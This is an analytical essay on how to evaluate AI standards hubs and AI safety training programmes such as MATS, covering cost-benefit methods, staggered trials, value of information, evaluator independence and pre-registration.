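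Sixteen of the 24 people who rated the statement agreed that the Hub was helping to give Britain an internationally recognised voice on AI standards. The evaluation counted a score of 6 or more out of 10 as agreement. Even if the 24 had been a random sample of users, the true share could have been anywhere from about 45% to 84%. The report also prints this statement twice with different results, 67% and 56%, one of which probably belongs to a similar statement about markets or policy.

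The evaluators acknowledged that their sample was small and that uninterested users were less likely to reply. Most of the 16 interviewees said the Hub was too new for them to judge its effect on the adoption of standards. As evidence of influence on policy, the evaluation cites mentions of the Hub in the government's AI White Paper and its science and technology strategy. But the Hub is DSIT's own project and DSIT published both documents, so the mentions don't necessarily show that the Hub changed the department's thinking.

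The AI Standards Hub says its website is now closed while BSI and the National Physical Laboratory take over the lead from the Alan Turing Institute. The handover is a good time for evaluators to collect baseline figures on how many firms use AI standards, which the pilot lacked. They should also reconsider what firms would do without the Hub's database. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, runs a newer database of more than 700 AI standards and reports, according to its *AI Standards for Global Impact*. This database is partly a substitute for the Hub's, but it is also partly the Hub's achievement, because the Hub is a partner in the project.

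### Putting a price on a standard

NIST has commissioned economic studies of its own programmes for decades. The study of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) shows how economists can estimate what would have happened without a standard. NIST chose AES through an open international competition, held from 1997 to 2000, to replace an ageing encryption method. Leech and colleagues estimated the value of AES in three steps.

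1. They interviewed people from NIST and industry, and cryptographers, some of whom had entered the competition, about what would have happened without it. From this they built a scenario in which firms used a patchwork of rival methods until about 2005, when something like Camellia, a Japanese method that international standards bodies approved that year, became widely accepted.
2. They asked makers and users of encryption what the patchwork would have cost them. For example, respondents estimated how many more hours they would have spent making different systems work together, and how many months later other standards that rely on AES would have appeared.
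3. They added up the avoided costs year by year and compared them with NIST's spending, which averaged about $2.6 million a year.

Of 169 respondents, 74 gave enough detail to calculate a benefit, and their benefits were worth 29 times what NIST spent. Leech and colleagues then estimated the benefits to all 169, which raised the ratio to 70. Extending the estimate to the respondents' parts of the economy raised the ratio to 1,976 and the benefits to about $250 billion. In its press release, NIST called the $250 billion a "minimum".

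The ratio of 29 is conservative in one way, because it includes only the benefits to those 74 respondents. But it depends on their guesses about what would have happened without AES. Schneier (2019) objected in *Calculating the Benefits of the Advanced Encryption Standard* that people would have accepted and used other methods. About a fifth of the respondents who were asked also thought that industry would have united around another strong method. Camellia is also an awkward stand-in, because some American experts believed that it would not have existed without NIST's competition.

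Even if nine-tenths of the benefit would have come anyway, the benefit-cost ratio would still be 2.9. The study is good evidence that AES was worth what NIST spent on it, and Schneier agreed that the benefits far exceeded the cost. The $250 billion estimate is much weaker. About 96% of it comes from assuming that the 169 respondents were typical of their industries, although many of them had answered an invitation that opened with a note from NIST's chief cybersecurity adviser.

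Other economists have looked for the effect of standards in national statistics. In a 2015 study for BSI, the consultancy Cebr estimated that standards accounted for about 37% of the growth in British labour productivity between 1921 and 2013. Such studies test whether productivity rises with the number of standards in force, after allowing for investment in things like machinery.

The main objection is that growth may lead to more standards. An expanding industry launches more products that have to work together and can spare more engineers to sit on committees, so the number of standards would rise with productivity even if standards did nothing to increase it.

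National estimates of the economic value of standards are also little help in judging a hub. Cebr found that a 1% increase in the number of standards went with about 0.11% higher productivity. The 346 standards in the Hub's database are roughly 1% of BSI's catalogue, but it would be a mistake to credit the Hub with the corresponding £3 billion or so a year, because other people wrote those standards and most would have existed without the Hub.

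### Did the hub create it, speed it up or improve it?

A hub that takes credit for a standard could be making any of three claims, and each needs different evidence.

It is rarely plausible that an international standard exists because of one hub, since many countries have to support it. An evaluator can check who wrote the first proposal and whether another body was already preparing a similar standard. If a rival standard would have appeared four years later, the hub only brought the benefits forward by those four years.

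**The standard came sooner.** Committees record the date of each stage, so an evaluator can compare a standard's progress with that of similar ones. But development times vary a lot. Suppose similar standards take 48 months on average, with a standard deviation of 12, and the hub's took 42. About 31% of standards would be finished at least that quickly without the hub's help, so one fast standard is very weak evidence that the hub sped things up.

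Late standards can delay the rules that depend on them, as happened with the EU's AI Act. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission asked European standards bodies in May 2023 to write standards on high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are unfinished. Partly for this reason, legislators postponed the rules for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products will now apply from August 2028.

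Suppose the credit rules would prevent 50 wrongful loan refusals a month. A 16-month delay would allow 800. A hub that helped finish the standards two months sooner might have prevented 100 of them, but only if the standard it worked on was holding up the law. Speeding up one standard achieves little while others are missing. Legislators also postponed the rules because some countries hadn't set up the bodies to enforce them, so finishing the standards on time might not have prevented the delay.

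**The standard is better or more widely used.** Rushing a standard can make it worse. Experts told Leech and colleagues about standards that people had adopted without enough thought, such as an early method of securing Wi-Fi, with costly results. An evaluator can test quality directly. Suppose a hub's participants persuade a committee to change a draft standard for testing AI systems. The evaluator plants 200 faults in a set of systems, then has some testers use the old draft and others the new one on those same systems. If the first group finds 90 faults and the second finds 140, the changes were useful. The evaluator still has to show that the hub's participants were responsible for the changes, and has to measure separately how widely the standard is used.

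### Following words into the final text

The Hub's partners told Taylor and colleagues that they would like to measure their impact by, for instance, the percentage increase in British participation in writing standards. But a hub could raise that figure by adding committee members who never speak. Counting comments would be no better, since anyone can submit dozens of punctuation corrections.

An evaluator can trace comments into the published standard. Suppose that people who used a hub submitted 300 comments on a draft and the committee accepted 120. Of those, 90 only tidied the wording and 30 changed what firms have to do. Other countries had already proposed 10 of the 30, and 12 of the remaining 20 came from people who had joined the committee before they heard of the hub. The hub can plausibly claim the other eight. The evaluator can examine these eight using contribution analysis,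 and ask engineers who don't know where the changes came from whether each one improved the standard.

The documents may be hard to get. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported a request for more openness about how European bodies write AI standards. The British hub has an advantage because BSI, which is about to become one of the hub's two leaders, collects British comments on draft standards. During the pilot, users clicked through from the hub to draft standards on BSI's website 793 times. The evaluation doesn't report how many then sent a comment, but BSI could probably find out.

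### Random audits

An evaluator can measure adoption more accurately by auditing a random sample of firms than by counting those that say they follow a standard or hold a certificate. Firms may exaggerate, and a certificate may cover only one office or product. The sample should come from a business register, not the hub's mailing list. The auditor should ask for the test records of a recent product, because a written policy is much easier to produce at short notice.

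Audits are expensive, so the evaluator can combine a few with a cheap survey. If 250 of 1,000 firms say they follow an AI standard, and auditors find that 30 of a random 50 of those really do, the true share is about 15%, not 25%. The auditors should also visit some firms that said no, in case they follow the standard without knowing its name.

Without audits, a survey could make good training look harmful, because managers who learn how much a standard requires may stop claiming to follow it. Some ARENA participants similarly realised only later how little they had known at the start.

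### Staggering the training

Audits show how many firms follow a standard but not why. *The interplay between AI standards, regulations*, Lexie White's account of the Hub's 2026 summit, reports a suggestion that organisations may be focusing on technical standards while regulation is still developing. If so, adoption could rise without a hub's help.

A hub can separate its own effect from such trends by introducing its training in stages, in random order. This would suit the British hub, whose partners reported more interest around London than elsewhere and suggested holding events in more cities. It could divide the country into 24 areas and offer in-person training in 12 randomly chosen areas now and in the other 12 two years later.

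Suppose 10% of firms in both groups of areas follow an AI standard at the start. After two years, 19% follow one in the areas with training and 13% in those still waiting. The 3-point rise in the waiting areas reflects laws, customers and publicity, so the training added about 6 points. Firms in the waiting areas may have picked up some of the material online, in which case the true effect is larger.

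Adding areas improves the chance of detecting an effect more than adding firms within each area, because neighbouring firms tend to resemble each other. With 50 firms in each area and a slight correlation between neighbours (0.02), the study would have about a 50% chance of detecting a 6-point effect. Doubling the number of firms in each area would raise that chance to about 64%, while doubling the number of areas would raise it to about 82%.

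Two years may also be too short for firms to adopt a standard fully. The evaluator could measure an earlier step as a surrogate outcome, such as whether a firm has compared its own testing with what the standard requires.

Staggering the hub's training by industry is riskier at the moment, even though users of the British hub asked for industry-specific material. British firms that sell recruitment software in the EU will face the AI Act's high-risk rules in December 2027, while makers of medical devices with built-in AI have until August 2028. If the hub trained the recruitment firms first, the law's effect would look like the effect of the training. Choosing at random which regions get training first, with the same mix of industries in each group, would avoid this.

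## Is a rigorous evaluation worth its cost when time is short?

A standards hub can stagger its training over two years and compare the results. Anyone who expects very powerful AI within a few years may think two years is too long to wait for an answer.

### The case for getting on with it

A participant in the discussion of Thomas-Walters's audit suggested that MATS fill one round by lottery. Ryan Kidd of MATS argued against this in 2026. He thinks that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, is probably only a few years away, so "every MATS cohort counts". A lottery might admit slightly weaker fellows, who would waste the best mentors' time, and MATS can't make its volunteer mentors accept fellows they didn't choose. The most important results, such as new research organisations, also take 6 to 18 months to appear. MATS now runs three fellowships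 a year, so two to five more rounds would begin in that time.

Kidd also doubted that the answer would change much, because most of the alternatives to fellowships already have plenty of money. Another participant went further and argued that young programmes should spend their evaluation budget on a talented manager with a short-term target, since the programmes do no harm. But a programme can do harm, for example by discouraging the people it rejects, and a manager with a badly chosen target may make things worse.

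Thomas-Walters replied that urgency is a reason to study past rounds. Comparing earlier fellows with near-miss applicants doesn't disturb any cohort or mentor, and the scores and many of the career records already exist. The comparison also suits MATS's aim of speeding up people's careers, because an evaluator can count the months until each person's first safety job.

The existing scores are inconvenient to use. According to MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, the summer 2026 round was the first with a centralised review. Before that, each group of mentors reviewed its own applicants, so an evaluator would have to combine scores from many reviewers with different standards. The summer 2026 scores are more consistent, but 18-month career results for those applicants won't exist until about the end of 2027.

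Old records can be useful straight away. MATS found in three rounds that a coding test predicted who got a place but not how mentors later rated the fellows' work. That is a good reason to reconsider how much weight the test gets. It doesn't prove the test is useless, because the fellows all did well on it and their scores differ too little to separate them.

MATS seems to want better evidence of its impact. *Impact Analyst* (2026), a job advertisement, describes MATS's understanding of that impact as "more qualitative than it should be". The analyst will be paid $140,000 to $185,000 to estimate what an additional fellow or mentor is worth and help decide how fast MATS should grow.

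### What is the answer worth?

Economists calculate the value of information by comparing the best choice someone can make now with the choices they would make if they knew more.

Suppose a funder is deciding whether to pay for one more round of a fellowship. The funder thinks there is a 60% chance that the fellowship changes careers, in which case the round is worth $15 million. Otherwise it is worth $4 million, for the research fellows do during it. The same money would certainly do $10 million of good elsewhere.

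Without a study, the round is worth 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 4, or $10.6 million on average, so the funder should narrowly prefer it to the $10 million alternative. A funder who knew whether the round worked would pay for it if it did and use the money elsewhere if it didn't, for an average of 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 10, or $13 million. An error-free study is therefore worth at most $2.4 million for this decision, all of it from the 40% of cases in which the funder would switch and gain $6 million.

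Small samples reduce the figure, but a small study can still be well worth having if the funder does not require a significant result. As in the earlier example, suppose an effective fellowship raises the share of people in AI safety jobs from 50% to 60%. A study of 100 fellows and 100 similar applicants then has only about a 30% chance of finding a significant gain. If the funder supports a fellowship only when the result is significant, the study is worth about $0.24 million, because the funder will turn down most effective fellowships. If the funder instead supports any fellowship with a measured gain above 5 points, the decision will be right about 76% of the time, and the same data are worth about $1.1 million.

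Delay also reduces a study's value. Suppose rounds start every four months, the funder makes a new decision before each one, and a study is worth $1.1 million for every later round it informs. A lottery in the first round would produce results after 18 months, and a study of past rounds would produce them after three months.

| Time until the answer stops mattering | Rounds a lottery can inform | Value | Rounds a study of past applicants can inform | Value |
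|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0 | $0 | 2 | $2.2 million |
| 2 years | 1 | $1.1 million | 5 | $5.5 million |
| 3 years | 4 | $4.4 million | 8 | $8.8 million |
| 5 years | 10 | $11 million | 14 | $15.4 million |

The table makes the study of past applicants look better than it is, because it leaves out that study's greater risk of bias. But it shows that Kidd's objection is a strong argument against running a lottery if powerful AI is a year or two away, and a weak one against using old records.

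A lottery would also give some places to weaker candidates whom mentors would have turned down. Suppose mentors can pick the stronger of two close candidates 60% of the time. Filling 60 places by coin toss would then admit the weaker candidate six more times, on average. If each of those cases loses $100,000 worth of research, the lottery loses $600,000 worth. That is more than the lottery is worth if only a year is left, but much less than it is worth if three years are left. MATS could reduce the loss by leaving its most sought-after mentors out of the lottery.

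The study's value also depends on whether the funder would act on the result. If the funder is already 90% sure that the fellowship works, even a perfect study is worth only $0.6 million. If Kidd is right about the alternatives and the best of them is worth only $3 million, the funder should pay for the round whatever the result, and the study is worth nothing for this decision. It might still help MATS choose between adding mentors and adding fellows, or help other funders and programmes.

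### Who should do it?

Kidd accepts that a capable outside team would be better than an in-house one, but doubts that many such teams exist. Experts disagree, for instance, about whether training models on human ratings has made AI safer or more dangerous, and an outsider who doesn't understand that dispute could easily measure the wrong things. He suspects that Coefficient Giving, which has not published its detailed reviews of MATS, would do the job better than most independent evaluators.

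Critics replied that knowing AI safety and knowing how to measure impact are different skills. A funder also has a different task, choosing the best available grants. GiveWell, for example, relies on specialists to measure the effects of the programmes it recommends. A funder that has already given a programme millions also has some reason to hope the money was well spent. Publishing its reviews would let others check the reasoning.

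Research in other fields suggests that independence matters, though not always. *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) compared evaluations of the same American education programmes. Studies that the programmes' developers carried out or paid for found effects 1.7 times as large as independent studies did. An outside firm's evaluation may therefore still overstate a programme's effects if the programme pays for it and can withhold the report. Wolf and colleagues found some evidence that developers do withhold disappointing results.

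If the same ratio held for fellowships, a funder who needs a gain of 5 points would have to see 8.5 points in a study the programme commissioned.

A review of 300 randomised trials of programmes to reduce reoffending also found larger effects when the evaluators had a lot of influence over the programme. The cynical explanation is that these evaluators wanted good results, but they may also have made sure that staff delivered the programme properly, in which case the larger effects are real. Welsh, Braga and Hollis-Peel (2012), in *Can Disciplined Passion Overcome the Cynical View?*, found no link between evaluators' involvement and effect size in 42 studies of policing. They think close involvement may be necessary to run such experiments at all.

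Central banks are a closer parallel to an AI safety institute that evaluates itself. After the 2008 financial crisis, several of them bought huge amounts of bonds to support the economy, a policy called quantitative easing (QE). Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues (2021) found in *Fifty shades of QE* that central banks' own researchers reported larger benefits from it than academics did. The banks' researchers who reported larger effects on output also had better careers there afterwards. Some of the differences lose statistical significance if extreme estimates count for less, and the banks' researchers may have understood the policy better. But a manager at an institute should avoid linking an analyst's promotion to favourable findings.

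The UK government suggests a compromise for its own evaluations, in which respected independent figures steer and review the work. In an evaluation of MATS, staff could supply the data, outsiders could decide in advance what counts as success, and AI safety researchers could judge the quality of fellows' work without knowing who had been a fellow.

### Fairness and consent

When a programme has more suitable applicants than places, it must turn some of them away, and selectors' rankings of close candidates already depend partly on luck. A lottery makes that luck visible, though it can seem cruel to an excellent applicant who loses a place by chance at a turning point in their career. A lottery is easiest to defend if the programme explains it before people apply and uses it only for candidates whom the selectors can't confidently separate.

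Some courses admit everyone who meets a fixed standard. A lottery for places would turn away people the course had room for, so randomly choosing who starts first would be fairer.

Studying old applications raises a different problem, because people applied to get a place, not to take part in research. Thomas-Walters recommends that programmes either ask past applicants for fresh consent or document why they have a legitimate interest in using the data. Either way, analysts should work without names and publish nothing about individuals.

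Asking for consent can bias the comparison. If 80% of former fellows agree but only 30% of rejected applicants do, the rejected applicants who agree may be mostly those whose careers went well, which would make the fellowship look less useful than it is. Relying on legitimate interest as the legal basis for using the data avoids this, but the programme should then tell applicants about the study and let them opt out. Kairos, which runs field-building programmes, is creating a database in which participants and job applicants agree in advance to share their information.

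The UK government's *Summary of Magenta Book Updates* (2026) forbids putting personal data into an AI system for government evaluations without explicit approval. Other programmes would be wise to follow the same rule if they are considering giving a chatbot their whole file to trace everyone's career.

### Writing down the test first

AI reduces the work an evaluation takes, but it also makes selective reporting easier. A programme could analyse its old applications in an afternoon, publish the result if it is flattering and leave it unpublished otherwise. Registering the analysis plan first makes this harder.

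*Transparency in Government Evaluation Research* (Blumenau, Nila and Rigterink, 2026), an annex to the Magenta Book, sets out the British government's new advice on evaluation transparency. Departments must list every planned, current and completed evaluation on a public register, which already holds more than 1,400 completed ones. Outsiders can then see if a department fails to publish a study. This would apply to an evaluation of AISI commissioned by DSIT.

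Evaluators should also finish and date their detailed plan before collecting or analysing data. The plan should include a statistical power calculation and can include "what if" rules. For example, evaluators of a fellowship might write, "If we trace fewer than 80% of rejected applicants, we will report a range instead of a single figure." Evaluators may change the plan later if they record the change and the reason.

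Blumenau and colleagues don't insist on publishing every plan, because publication can take too much work for a small study or reveal sensitive information. Government evaluators can instead email a dated copy to the Evaluation Task Force, a unit in the Cabinet Office. This would suit AISI well, because an evaluator could deposit the tests and probabilities for a secret case before opening the developer's files, and a cleared reviewer could check later that nobody had changed them.

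Registering a plan in advance is a weaker safeguard for studies of past applicants, because staff may already know roughly how those applicants turned out. The plan should state who has seen which data, and someone who hasn't seen any of it should choose which outcomes to measure.

### Testing one step at a time

The UK government's *Test and Learn* (2026), another new annex, describes a middle course between a full evaluation and none. Officials first explore the problem, then design solutions with the people who will use them, test the doubtful parts on a small scale, and carry out a full evaluation only once the programme is stable. The first assumption they test is the one that matters most and has the least evidence behind it. Before each test, they agree on which results would lead them to continue, change course or stop.

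The Ministry of Justice used this approach when it wanted prisoners to work a 35-hour week, trying the idea in one workshop for one week. Lunch arrived too early, some prisoners struggled to get to medical appointments and legal visits, and attendance fell. The team said it had learned more in that week than it would have in six months of planning, and it then spent three months on the problems. The test couldn't show whether longer hours reduce reoffending, but it stopped the ministry from rolling out an unworkable timetable.

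When results take years, the government advises measuring early signs of them instead. One method is a "nimble" randomised trial, which compares different versions of a single programme feature. MATS could admit its fellows as usual, then give a random half of them an extra weekly session on choosing research problems. At the end, experts could score everyone's project without knowing who had the sessions. Kidd suggested such a panel as a quick measure.

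With 120 fellows, and scores that typically vary by 2 points on a ten-point scale, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 1 point. Three rounds combined could detect a gap of about 0.6 points. No applicant loses a place, and no mentor has to accept anyone. But the trial tests only whether the sessions help, not whether the fellowship as a whole does, and a better project may not lead to a better career.

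AISI could test its reports in the same way. It could include a suggested fix with a random half of the weaknesses it reports to developers, then compare how many days the weaknesses in each half stay open. This would help AISI write better reports, but it would not show what would happen if AISI sent none.

Funders could use Test and Learn as an excuse to put off a full evaluation. The government recommends a full evaluation only once a programme is stable, and AI safety programmes rarely are. In 2026 alone, MATS centralised its selection, moved to three rounds a year and added tracks in biosecurity and field-building. A funder should therefore set a date for the full evaluation at the start and keep to it even if the programme is still changing.

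### How much evaluation does a body need?

1. Name the next decision about the body, the person who will make it and the date. If no finding could change the decision, publish clear figures, with response rates, and spend nothing more on studying it.

2. Estimate the most that the truth could be worth by multiplying the chance that the present choice is wrong by the cost of being wrong. If there is a 30% chance that a small course does $100,000 less good a year than the best alternative, the answer is worth at most $30,000 a year. If there is a 20% chance that a safety institute does £36 million less good a year, the answer is worth up to £7.2 million a year. Add something if other bodies could use the findings.

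3. Look at existing records first. For a training programme these are old scores and public career histories, and for an institute they are emails, drafts and developers' logs.

4. Check whether a new study would report before the decision, and whether its likely error is small enough to be useful. If not, run a quick test of the riskiest early assumption. Several small courses can share the cost of a study that none of them could justify alone.

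5. Choose the evaluator to fit the use. Staff can test improvements themselves, but someone whose job and budget don't depend on the result should lead any study that decides whether the funding continues. Date the plan and store it where staff can't alter it.

6. Spend well below the ceiling from step 2, since no real study is free of error. Go through the steps again when the next funding decision approaches or the body changes what it does.
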